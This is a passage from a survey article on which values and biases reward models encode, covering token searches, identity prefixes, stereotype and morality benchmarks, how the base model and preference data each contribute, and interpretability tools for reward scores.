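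A low score here could mean that the reward model gives low scores to statements in favour of the group, or to any short answer that names the group. The "worst thing" question helps to distinguish these, because a model that had learned to disparage a group should give its name a high score as an answer. When the researchers searched for the lowest-scoring two-token answers, they found "Jews" for both "greatest" and "worst", each time beside a fragment of code. This suggests that the model scores the word itself low, rather than favourable statements about the people, but the result comes from only one reward model, and the code would have lowered the score anyway.

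An aversion of this kind can still do harm, because an assistant trained on such scores might avoid mentioning a group even where the mention is harmless or useful. Christian and colleagues call the aversion linguistic erasure. To find out whether this happens, somebody would have to score ordinary sentences about different groups.

### From one word to longer answers

Reward models are trained mostly on responses much longer than one word, so Christian and colleagues tested whether the patterns extend beyond one-word answers. They adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that others had developed to break assistants' safety training. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. It uses gradients to choose the swaps, which requires access to the network's internals, so this check goes beyond behavioural analysis.

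They ran it on the small Gemma-based model. For "greatest thing ever", one of the best short answers was "LOVE" between double asterisks, which mark bold text. It scored 9.0, while "LOVE" alone had scored 4.6, so nearly half of the score came from the asterisks. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' finding that other reward models give higher scores to bold text.

When the researchers dropped the one-word limit and asked for the best thing ever, the highest-scoring answer, at 9.7, was an ungrammatical, enthusiastic one about "authentic Love". Another high-scoring answer was that the matter is subjective. For the worst thing, the highest-scoring answers also avoided naming anything, and one included "This famous response WINS!" Strings of code scored lowest on both questions.

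The broad patterns from single words therefore carried over to longer answers, with warm words and non-committal answers scoring high and code scoring low. But the check covers one reward model, and the researchers didn't repeat the framing tests or the human comparison on longer answers. The algorithm also finds extreme strings that no assistant would write. In an ordinary response, facts, reasoning and tone may each affect the score more than whether a word like "freedom" appears.

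### Whose opinions reward models favour

Survey questions are more realistic and have longer answers. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with groups of people, using two datasets. OpinionQA contains answers to 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys in the US, with respondents sorted into 60 groups by age, income, religion and other traits. PRISM is a collection of conversations in which people with known backgrounds rated language models' responses.

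For each question, Elle scored every answer option and converted the scores into shares:

share of option A = e^(r(A)) / (sum of e^(r) over all options)

An extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options converts the reward model's scores into a share for each option. These shares are then compared with the shares of a group's members who chose each option. For questions with ordered answers, the difference is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far people would have to move along the scale to turn one set of shares into the other. Alignment is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the largest possible distance.

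Suppose a reward model scores "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" at 1, 0 and 0. These scores convert to shares of 58%, 21% and 21%. If a group's answers split 40%, 40% and 20%, the model's alignment with the group is 0.91.

Elle found that overall alignment depended much more on the reward model than on the group. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for a 7-billion-parameter Pythia model. But the groups, ranked by alignment, came in a similar order across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. The reward models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and worst with some religious groups and people at the political extremes.

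The alignment measure has a weakness that makes these results hard to interpret. Doubling every score in the example leaves the reward model's ranking unchanged but lowers the alignment from 0.91 to 0.76. A reward model that gave all three options the same score, and so showed no preference, would get 0.90. High alignment may mean only that a reward model's scores are close together. This could also explain the similar ordering of groups. When a group's members disagree, their answers are spread across the options, which puts them closer to any flat set of shares.

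Matching a group's spread of opinions is also different from rewarding one of them, because training can turn even a small lead in score into a consistent preference. A more useful measure of whose opinions an assistant would adopt would be how often the top-scoring option is the one most of the group chose.

Elle then tried to steer the reward models by describing a person in the prompt. One method gave a short biography, another told the reward model to answer as a member of the target group, and the third added a survey question about the relevant trait, along with its answer. All three had small effects, and most reward models matched the target group better without steering. Describing a person in the prompt is therefore not a reliable way to personalise a reward model, at least for the models tested, most of which date from 2023.

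### Does naming a group change the score?

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested identity more directly in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* by adding a short sentence, such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man", to the start of a response. The resulting counterfactual pairs differ only in that sentence, and making them doesn't require a rewriter. The researchers trained reward models from seven base models, on advice from Reddit (where votes show which comment people preferred) and on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Unlike most reward models, theirs took both responses as input together and compared them.

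The first measure is how often one prefix beats another when both are attached to the same response, which should be 50% of the time. The second is how much accuracy changes when the better and worse responses have different prefixes, which should be zero.

A Llama 2 reward model trained on legal advice scored answers higher with the prefix "I am a woman." than with no prefix 98.8% of the time, and higher than with "I am a man." about 90% of the time. It scored "I am black." above "I am white." about 79% of the time. The model's accuracy was normally 79%. Adding "I am a woman." to just the worse answer lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, and adding it to just the better answer raised it by 9. On advice about human resources, adding "I am a man." to the better answer and "I am a woman." to the worse one reduced accuracy to 47%, which is below chance.

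The direction of these preferences depends on the dataset, so the results don't show that the reward models value women or Black people more highly. On the Reddit data, almost any such prefix scored higher than none, perhaps because commenters who speak from personal experience get more votes. On Anthropic's data, where a language model wrote the responses, the reward models generally scored the versions without a prefix highest, and "I am white." tended to score higher than "I am black." The more reliable finding is that an irrelevant sentence about identity can outweigh real differences in quality.

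The prefixes are also artificial, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, since an assistant has no reason to begin a response with "I am a woman." More natural signals of identity, such as dialect, can also affect scores. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared matched texts in White Mainstream English and African American Language, and found that reward models penalise African American Language.

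Kumar and colleagues reduced the prefix effect fairly easily. They added versions of each training pair with randomly chosen prefixes and kept the original labels, so the prefix carried no information about quality. This greatly reduced the changes in accuracy that prefixes caused, with little loss of accuracy on normal data. Training with prefixes about race also reduced the effect of prefixes about gender, and vice versa.

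### Stereotypes, safety and moral judgement

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Misaligned by Reward*, converted five existing datasets into preference pairs:

- **Gretel** has 1,183 prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe response.
- **Moral Stories** has 1,000 short stories in which a character either follows or breaks a social norm.
- **ETHICS** has 24,920 pairs about fairness, duty, character, pleasantness and everyday morality.
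- **StereoSet** has 2,123 pairs in which one sentence fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. After "My professor is a Hispanic man", for example, the options are "He came here illegally" and "He is a legal citizen".
- **WinoGender** has 240 sentences about people at work, in versions that differ only in the pronoun.

The first version of the study tested five older reward models and two chat models, none of which exceeded 71% on Gretel, Moral Stories or ETHICS. A revised version, retitled *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, covers 27 models and examines five stronger reward models closely. These five scored 84–92% on Gretel, 88–95% on Moral Stories and 70–75% on ETHICS. The low scores in the first version are therefore weak evidence about newer reward models. The same caution applies to Elle's findings, because four of the seven reward models in that study were among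 the older five.

On StereoSet, the average hides opposite tendencies. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each reward model gave a higher score to the sentence that contradicts the stereotype, calculated from the published log-odds.

| Reward model | All pairs | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 49% | 36% | 42% | 57% | 60% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 46% | 33% | 39% | 54% | 54% |
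| INF-ORM-70B | 47% | 37% | 39% | 56% | 56% |
| InternLM2-7B | 59% | 48% | 52% | 67% | 67% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 45% | 36% | 40% | 50% | 58% |

Skywork-8B looks neutral overall, at 49%, but it favours stereotypes about gender and disfavours those about race. The figures for religion come from only 78 pairs. Developers may have worked harder to remove racial and religious stereotypes, or labellers may object to them more, but we can't tell which from the scores.

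Among the 24 models with published RewardBench results, those with higher scores tended to be more accurate on the three moral and safety datasets (a rank correlation of 0.80 with their average). They also tended to show fewer stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.53). For gender, the correlations were −0.37 on StereoSet and −0.09 on WinoGender, neither statistically significant. Improving a reward model's general accuracy doesn't seem to remove gender stereotypes.

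### Do the values survive a change of prompt?

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also rescored four of their tests with different prompts, and some results changed substantially. For everyday morality, the original prompt asked whether "the following action" was morally acceptable, and the response described an action. INF-ORM-70B scored the acceptable action higher in only 39% of well-matched pairs. When the prompt instead asked for a description of a morally acceptable action, the figure for the same pairs rose to 99.6%.

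The reward model had not changed. The original prompt called for a yes or no answer, so neither description was a sensible reply, and the scores reflected something other than morality. A researcher who had used only that prompt would have reported that strong reward models can't distinguish right from wrong. On the questions about pleasantness, a similar change to the prompt raised the five reward models' accuracy from 42–59% to 69–79%.

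Some stereotype results were unstable too. InternLM2-7B preferred the sentence that contradicts a stereotype in 59% of pairs under the first prompt, and in 45% under a second prompt that added an instruction to continue the text. But for gender, profession and race, every clear preference under the first prompt kept its direction under the second. The tendency to favour gender stereotypes is therefore the best candidate here for a stable preference, although two prompts are a small sample.

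WinoGender was the least reliable test. Skywork-8B preferred the female version of a sentence in 27% of pairs with the original prompt and 39% with the new one. Changing only the batch size altered 2% to 20% of the reward models' choices, so small differences on this test are noise.

A reward model may also show a preference on one dataset but not on another meant to measure the same thing. Elle agrees with Ghazaryan and Dönmez that UltraRM, an older reward model, favours stereotypes on StereoSet. But on BBQ, where the reward model must pick the right answer to a question about two people, Elle found that UltraRM was one of the better models. Beaver, another reward model, showed no clear preference on StereoSet but tended towards stereotyped answers on BBQ.

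### Favouring a value and rewarding the behaviour

In most of these tests, the reward model scores words, opinions or descriptions of what people do. Gretel comes closest to testing behaviour, because it compares responses that an assistant might give to a user.

Beaver's result on Moral Stories did not predict its result on Gretel. It preferred the story in which the character follows the norm in 70% of Moral Stories pairs, the best result in the first version of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's study, but it preferred the safe response in only 14% of Gretel pairs.

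The result on the stories may not reflect moral judgement. In one story, a man can't find his toothbrush. In one version he buys a new one and a colleague compliments him on his teeth, and in the other he uses his partner's toothbrush and his partner throws him out. A reward model that gives happier text a higher score would pass. To show that the character's choice makes the difference, both versions of each story would need the same ending.

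The way Beaver was made probably explains the result on Gretel. Its developers trained one model to score helpfulness and a separate one to score harm, so training did less to make the helpfulness model give low scores to responses that complied with dangerous requests. In their system, the harm model was meant to penalize those responses, but a developer who used Beaver's helpfulness scores alone would be training an assistant to comply with dangerous requests.

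## Where the preferences come from: the base model and the preference data

Beaver's low safety score probably comes from how its developers trained it, but the cause of a preference is usually harder to find. A reward model learns from preference pairs, but it starts as a base model that has already learned from far more text. If it scores "freedom" above "love", either the pairs or the base model could be the reason. A developer who wants to change the preference needs to know which, because relabelling pairs should help if the labels taught it, while a preference from the base model may require much more data or a different base model.

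To separate the effect of the base model from that of the preference data, researchers have to vary one and keep the other fixed. Published reward models rarely allow this because they tend to differ in both.

### Agency and communion words in ten reward models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues' follow-up to their exhaustive token search, examines the base model's influence. In the earlier search, the choice of base model appeared to account for about 27% of the variation in how differently two reward models ranked tokens. The follow-up uses the same ten reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2.

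The researchers needed a way to group words by value without relying on their own judgement, so they took a dictionary that psychologists had already validated. It covers the "Big Two" values. Agency concerns the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success", "freedom" and "ability". Communion concerns relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". (Agency is only a category of words here, not a kind of behaviour.)

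The researchers scored these words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for something good, such as the greatest thing ever or the best thing in the world, and half for something bad. For each reward model and prompt, they ranked the words by score and took the median rank of each group of words.

On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts, so a general preference for one group of words can't explain them.

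The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. This means the families overlap a good deal. If both follow a bell curve, a value drawn from the higher family will exceed one drawn from the lower family about 61% of the time, compared with 50% with no difference.

The preferences are also relative. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Llama-based models therefore had more agency words than Gemma-based models but still fewer agency words than communion words, so these results don't show that they put freedom above love in general.

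A second dictionary, covering five moral values, gave less consistent results. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On negative prompts, only the difference for care reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may partly reflect how the models score those words regardless of the prompt.

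A further weakness of the comparison is that the two groups differ in more than their base models. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion, and their developers used different data and methods. The researchers therefore looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves.

The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) differed in the probabilities they gave to 82 nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama again ranked agency words higher on positive prompts, Gemma ranked communion words higher, and both differences reversed on negative prompts. The pretrained versions, which Meta and Google had not yet trained to act as assistants, showed the same pattern.

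### Reading the difference between two language models as a reward

The mathematics of RLHF makes it possible to express such a difference as a reward. Suppose training starts from a language model that gives response y to prompt x the probability π₁(y|x). If training maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from that model, the best possible result is a model with probabilities

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

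Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · [log π₂(y|x) − log π₁(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The rest is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, which anyone with access to them can calculate.

The formula applies even if the second model wasn't trained from the first. Researchers can take Gemma as the starting point and ask what reward would have turned it into Llama. Responses score highly on this implicit reward if they are more probable under Llama than under Gemma.

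In practice the raw difference gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever use. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 1% and Llama gives it 10%. The difference in natural logarithms is 2.3. If a stray code fragment has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama, its difference is 6.9, three times as large. The researchers therefore weight each difference by the average of the two probabilities. With p for the first model's probability and q for the second's, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

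MWLR = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

In the example, "Freedom" now scores 0.13 and the code fragment almost exactly zero. Swapping the two models changes only the sign of each score.

The researchers tested the weighted score by training a copy of Gemma to answer questions about the best thing ever with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then used the score to compare this copy with the original on prompts left out of the training, and all ten words ranked at the top.

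They then compared the real Gemma and Llama models on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of about 85,500 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50, and "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, just above the double asterisk that marks bold text. Llama's side of the list also contained "Friend" and fragments such as "Un" and "Cur", which are probably the beginnings of longer answers. "Freedom" and "Love" fit the agency and communion pattern better than the list as a whole does.

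The same comparison between seven Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) and three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion) gives 21 pairs. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21, and "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens, so the difference is unlikely to be an accident of one model. But the 21 results are not independent, since they come from ten models and a single prompt. The gap mostly grew with model size, but the score depends on the probabilities themselves, so larger models may show a wider gap partly because they put more probability on a single answer.

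An implicit reward also doesn't reliably predict how a trained reward model will behave. Razin and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit reward models, which are defined by a language model's own probabilities, rely more on superficial cues in individual tokens than reward models with a separate scoring layer.

### How much preference data it takes to shrink the difference

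*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tests this directly by training reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference pairs with identical settings. It uses two datasets, Skywork, which has about 77,000 pairs, and Unified Feedback, from which it takes sets of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs.

They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and used each saved version to score every token in its vocabulary. On the Skywork data, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was largest at the first measurement, after each had trained on 16,000 pairs. It narrowed over the next few measurements and levelled off about a third of the way through training, but never closed.

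The models' convergence is visible in how they ranked individual words. The Gemma-based model came to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama-based model moved in the opposite direction, ranking "families" and "marriages" higher and "decision" and "accuracy" lower.

Across the finished models, the gap between Llama and Gemma depended on the amount of preference data and very little on its source. About 100,000 pairs or more were needed to largely remove the gap. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, since every run went through its data twice. But the gap in the Skywork run stopped shrinking long before the end, so more steps on the same data probably wouldn't have closed it.

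Two further results suggest that 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. The researchers trained a third set of models from Qwen2.5-3B, which favoured communion words even more than Gemma did. Its difference from the others did not narrow at all on the Skywork data, and it remained after 106,000 pairs. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based models also differed greatly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences.

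These runs are the best evidence that reward models inherit value differences, because they all used the same pairs and settings. But the models were small, and the runs used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights might let the data override the base model sooner. The measurements during training also used only the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

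### Where the data leave room for the base model

A preference dataset may contain few comparisons that bear on whether freedom is better than love. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the Skywork dataset with 81,973 pairs, at least 37,850 of which concern mathematics or programming. A reward model can fit such pairs very well and still rank "freedom" and "love" in whichever order its base model makes easiest to learn.

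Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed how much a preference dataset can leave undetermined about the reward models trained on it. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes. Within each size, they varied only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text each version was trained on. They then trained five reward models from each version, again varying only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for each task at each size.

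The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs like those in training. At the largest size, accuracy on helpful dialogues averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more closely.

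Two base models that differ only by chance can therefore produce reward models that make different choices, so a difference between one Llama model and one Gemma model would be weak evidence about the text that Meta and Google used. The consistency across 21 pairs of models, however, points to something systematic about the two families.

A political preference with no obvious source in the data may be another example. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using three sizes of the Pythia language model and four datasets of facts. They scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, although right-leaning statements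 scored higher on some topics, such as taxation.

Fulay and colleagues looked for an explanation in the data. They estimated that about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others was political, and they removed the political examples they found before training. They also trained a simple model that could learn only from short sequences of words. It reproduced the political pattern on just one of the four datasets, so differences in wording don't explain most of it either. The base model is therefore a plausible source, but the experiment can't confirm this because every reward model started from Pythia, and the researchers leave the question open.

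### What training on one dataset changes

Researchers can measure what a dataset contributes by keeping the base model fixed and changing the data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two open reward models built on DeBERTa. Both were trained on three datasets for question answering, summarization and instruction following, but only one was also trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

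The researchers had GPT-4-turbo label each text in HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, are "target" features that the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17 are "spoiler" features that a reward model might learn by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted a regression to the scores:

r(t) = α + β₁f₁(t) + β₂f₂(t) + … + error

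Each f is 1 if text t has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each pair has its own constant α, so the regression effectively compares responses to the same prompt. Each β is a "feature imprint", the average difference in score between texts with and without that feature when the other labelled features are the same.

The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model trained without HH-RLHF and 2.09 in the model trained with it. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 in the first and 0.81 in the second. The two models' scores cover similar ranges, about 14 and 15 points, so the comparison is reasonable. Since the base model and the other three datasets were the same, HH-RLHF is the most likely cause of the differences.

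A feature imprint is weaker evidence than a counterfactual pair about what raises the score. The regression can control only for the features that GPT-4-turbo labelled, so if harmless responses also tend to be shorter or more relevant, the imprint of harmlessness may include part of those effects. Some labels also changed when the researchers used a different language model to assign them.

Revel and colleagues also counted how often a reward model gives a higher score to the response people rejected, which they call "alignment resistance". The rate was 43% without HH-RLHF and 26% with it. The table compares the two models on the same pairs. The last column uses GPT-4-turbo's labels as a second opinion on which response was more helpful or harmless.

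| Agreement with the human label | Share of pairs | GPT-4-turbo agrees with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Both models agree | 48% | 86% |
| Only the model trained on HH-RLHF agrees | 26% | 74% |
| Neither model agrees | 18% | 34% |
| Only the model without HH-RLHF agrees | 8% | 47% |

Much of the "resistance" may be noise in the labels rather than something in the reward model that withstood training. GPT-4-turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two responses in 73% of all pairs, and the researchers read pairs themselves and confirmed that the responses were often indistinguishable. Where GPT-4-turbo did find a difference, its judgement contradicted the human label in about two thirds of the pairs that both reward models got "wrong". Some of those labels were probably mistakes, and a reward model's disagreement with a mistaken label is not an error.

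The researchers suggest two other causes: conflicts between HH-RLHF and the other training datasets, and conflicts with what DeBERTa learned in pretraining. They could not test the second because they had no access to the pretraining data. The 26% resistance rate is therefore not an estimate of the base model's influence.

### Reading preferences from the dataset itself

SEAL needs a list of features chosen in advance, whereas *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) extracts the features from the preference data. It distinguishes a dataset's "measurable" preferences, the ways the two responses in a pair differ, from its "expressed" preferences, the differences that predict which response people chose. If no pair contrasts a cautious answer with a bold one, a reward model can't learn anything about caution from the labels.

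The method has three steps:

1. **Find the differences.** An embedding model converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild this difference from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair.
2. **Describe them.** GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the responses. Another language model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results match the feature.
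3. **Relate them to the labels.** A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. The table shows some of the results as changes in win rate, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
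|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
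| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Movva and colleagues tested how much of the labelling these features capture by using them to predict which response people chose. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features averaged 0.672, and a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.766. The researchers calculated that the features achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The rest could come from finer detail that 32 features can't express, or from information about the prompt, which the method mostly ignores.

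In one dataset, some annotators explained their choices in writing. About 60% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one feature active for the pair the annotator had judged, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

These are correlations, and some are misleading if taken at face value. For example, Community Alignment's annotators appeared to dislike sustainability, which is surprising because three quarters of them described themselves as left-leaning or centrist. The examples suggest that they disliked it because it had little to do with the question. A reward model might still learn to give sustainability a low score everywhere, even when a user asks about it.

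The source of the responses also affects what a reward model can learn from a dataset. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment used one language model to write four responses reflecting diverse values, and these differ more in content.

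The strongest evidence that labels cause a preference comes from changing the labels. In LMArena, the feature for refusals was most active where one response refused a harmful request and the other complied, and users usually voted for the one that complied. The researchers reversed the labels of up to 1,000 such pairs and trained reward models from the same Llama base. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% with the original labels, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2% with 1,000 pairs reversed. Accuracy on the other questions hardly changed.

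Another approach tries to trace a preference back to individual pairs. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) planted a bias towards length or sycophancy by reversing labels in sets of 15,000 pairs, then estimated how much each pair had influenced the reward model. These estimates identified the altered pairs better than the alternatives tested, though biases that arise naturally may be more diffuse.

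### When both sources push the same way

If the base model and the data favour the same attribute, changing one of them may have no visible effect. Suppose the labels favour an attribute 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.0 in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training pushes the difference towards 1.0 and then stops, so a reward model built on a neutral base model would end up with the same difference as one whose base model already led to a difference of 1.0.

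| | Data with no relevant pairs | Data that favour the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral base model | 0 | 1.0 |
| Base model that favours the attribute | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A researcher who starts in the bottom right cell and changes only the data still finds a difference of 1.0, and might conclude that the data don't matter. Changing only the base model also leaves the difference at 1.0, which suggests that the base model doesn't matter. The researcher needs all four cells to see that either the data or the base model is enough to produce the difference alone.

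The Skywork data show how easily such an overlap can arise. In 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs in the early version, Llama models wrote both responses and ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3, chose the better one. Llama's general style should largely cancel out because both responses share it, but the labels reflect ArmoRM's preferences. If a Llama-based reward model trained on these pairs favours agency words, some of that preference could come directly from Llama and some through ArmoRM's labels. A Gemma-based model trained on the same pairs could also pick up some of Llama's preferences.

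A full design trains each of several base models on each of several datasets and repeats every combination with different random seeds. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this design in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to study 32 cognitive biases in assistants, such as the framing effect. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets with three seeds. Models that shared a base model resembled each other more than models that shared a dataset. On a measure of clustering quality with a maximum of 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by dataset scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so neither grouping explains most of the variation.

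Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained assistants using every combination of two base models, two feedback datasets and two training methods (*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*). They asked the assistants how a speaker would describe, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated from the answers how much weight each assistant gave to being informative and to being kind. Training on UltraFeedback increased the weight on being informative, and training on HH-RLHF generally increased the weight on being kind. But training did not bring the assistants built on Qwen and those built on Llama to the same balance between the two. The study tested assistants, so it supports findings about reward models only indirectly.

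Even a crossed design can miss an overlap if every dataset favours the same preference. It helps to include data that oppose the suspected preference, as Movva and colleagues did by reversing labels. If the preference disappears, the labels can control it, though they may not have created it. If it persists despite many opposing labels, the base model is the more likely source.

The two sources are also less distinct than their names suggest. The Llama and Gemma models in the controlled runs were instruction-tuned versions, which Meta and Google had already trained to behave as assistants. Some of what a reward model inherits from such a "base model" may therefore come from earlier preference data. But the pretrained versions' word probabilities show the same pattern, which suggests that much of what is inherited comes from pretraining. A more direct test would be to train reward models from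 the pretrained versions on the same preference pairs.

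## Whether the findings hold inside the reward model and in the assistants trained on it

Behavioural findings describe the scores a reward model gives. A description that predicts those scores may not describe what the network computes, and a preference in the reward model may never appear in the assistant trained on it.

Suppose that adding bold text raises a reward model's score on every prompt a researcher tries. The model may be responding to the asterisks themselves, or to signs of careful editing, such as bold text. Both explanations fit the tests, but only the first implies that putting random words in bold would also raise the score. Either way, the bias will not affect an assistant that never writes bold text during training.

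### The score as a sum of contributions

The scoring layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the final internal state h:

r = w · h + b

The weights w define a direction. States further along it get higher scores, and a change at right angles to it doesn't affect the score. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, April 2026) is an open-source library that adapts existing tools for studying language models to reward models. It uses the direction of w to break scores into parts.

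Models like Llama process text in layers, each with two parts. An attention part brings in information from other tokens, and a part called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the state at each token separately. Each part adds its output to a running total, so the final state is the sum of the starting state h₀ and all these outputs. In a network with 32 layers, the score is therefore

r = w · h₀ + (w · a₁ + w · m₁) + … + (w · a₃₂ + w · m₃₂) + b

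where a and m are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts. If a state had only two numbers and w were (2, −1), an output of (1, 0) would add 2 points to the score and an output of (0, 3) would subtract 3. (The network also rescales the total before scoring it, which Nadaf treats as part of the scoring layer.)

Applying w to the running total after each layer gives the score the network would produce if it stopped at that layer. For a preference pair, this shows how deep in the network the two responses' scores diverge.

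### Two methods that disagree

Nadaf tried the library on ArmoRM and an older Skywork model, both with 8 billion parameters, using about 695 pairs from RewardBench. In the Skywork model, the gap typically reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. In ArmoRM, it reached that point earlier, at 64% to 78%, and the point varied more from pair to pair. In both models, the MLP in the last layer was almost always among the ten largest contributors to the score.

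This suggests that preferences form near the end of the network, but a causal test called activation patching gave different results. The researcher runs the network on the preferred response, replaces the output of one part with what that part produced for the rejected response, and records how much the score changes. Parts with larger contributions did not tend to have larger causal effects. Across the 64 parts, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

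On one helpfulness pair, the last MLP in the Skywork model contributed 5.60 points, more than any other part, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points, although its contribution was unremarkable. Nadaf thinks this is because other parts can compensate for a change late in the network, while every later layer depends on the first ones.

The patching result needs caution too. The average gap between the two responses in Skywork's helpfulness pairs was 6.4 points, so a 30-point change is several times larger than a typical preference. Swapping early outputs between two different texts probably scrambles the input instead of carrying over whatever made one response better. Nadaf also patched only one pair in each of three categories. The experiment shows that a part's contribution doesn't reliably indicate its causal importance, but it doesn't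 establish where either model computes its preferences.

The library's internal and behavioural tests also gave conflicting results. Nadaf extracted a direction for each of six concepts from contrasting texts and added it to the Skywork model's internal state. The direction for agreement raised the score most, by about 1.00 per unit added, and those for verbosity and confidence raised it by 0.91 and 0.77. But when Nadaf compared pairs of written responses, the same model gave lower scores to the sycophantic, longer and more confident versions.

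The behavioural test used only two or three pairs for each of these biases, so it could easily be wrong. The internal test is also open to doubt, because the direction for hedging raised the score too, by 0.71, although hedging is roughly the opposite of confidence. All six directions had positive effects of similar size, which would happen if each had picked up some general quality of good answers as well as the concept it was named after. The labels on internal directions therefore need checking as much as the labels on attributes do.

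The corrections by Fein and colleagues largely worked for length but not for sycophancy. The length result is better evidence that a behavioural description can match something inside the network. But a description that fits the scores well may have no simple counterpart there, as the sycophancy result suggests.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Movva and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to preference data, but researchers can also apply them to a network's internal state. The autoencoder learns to rebuild that state from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it.

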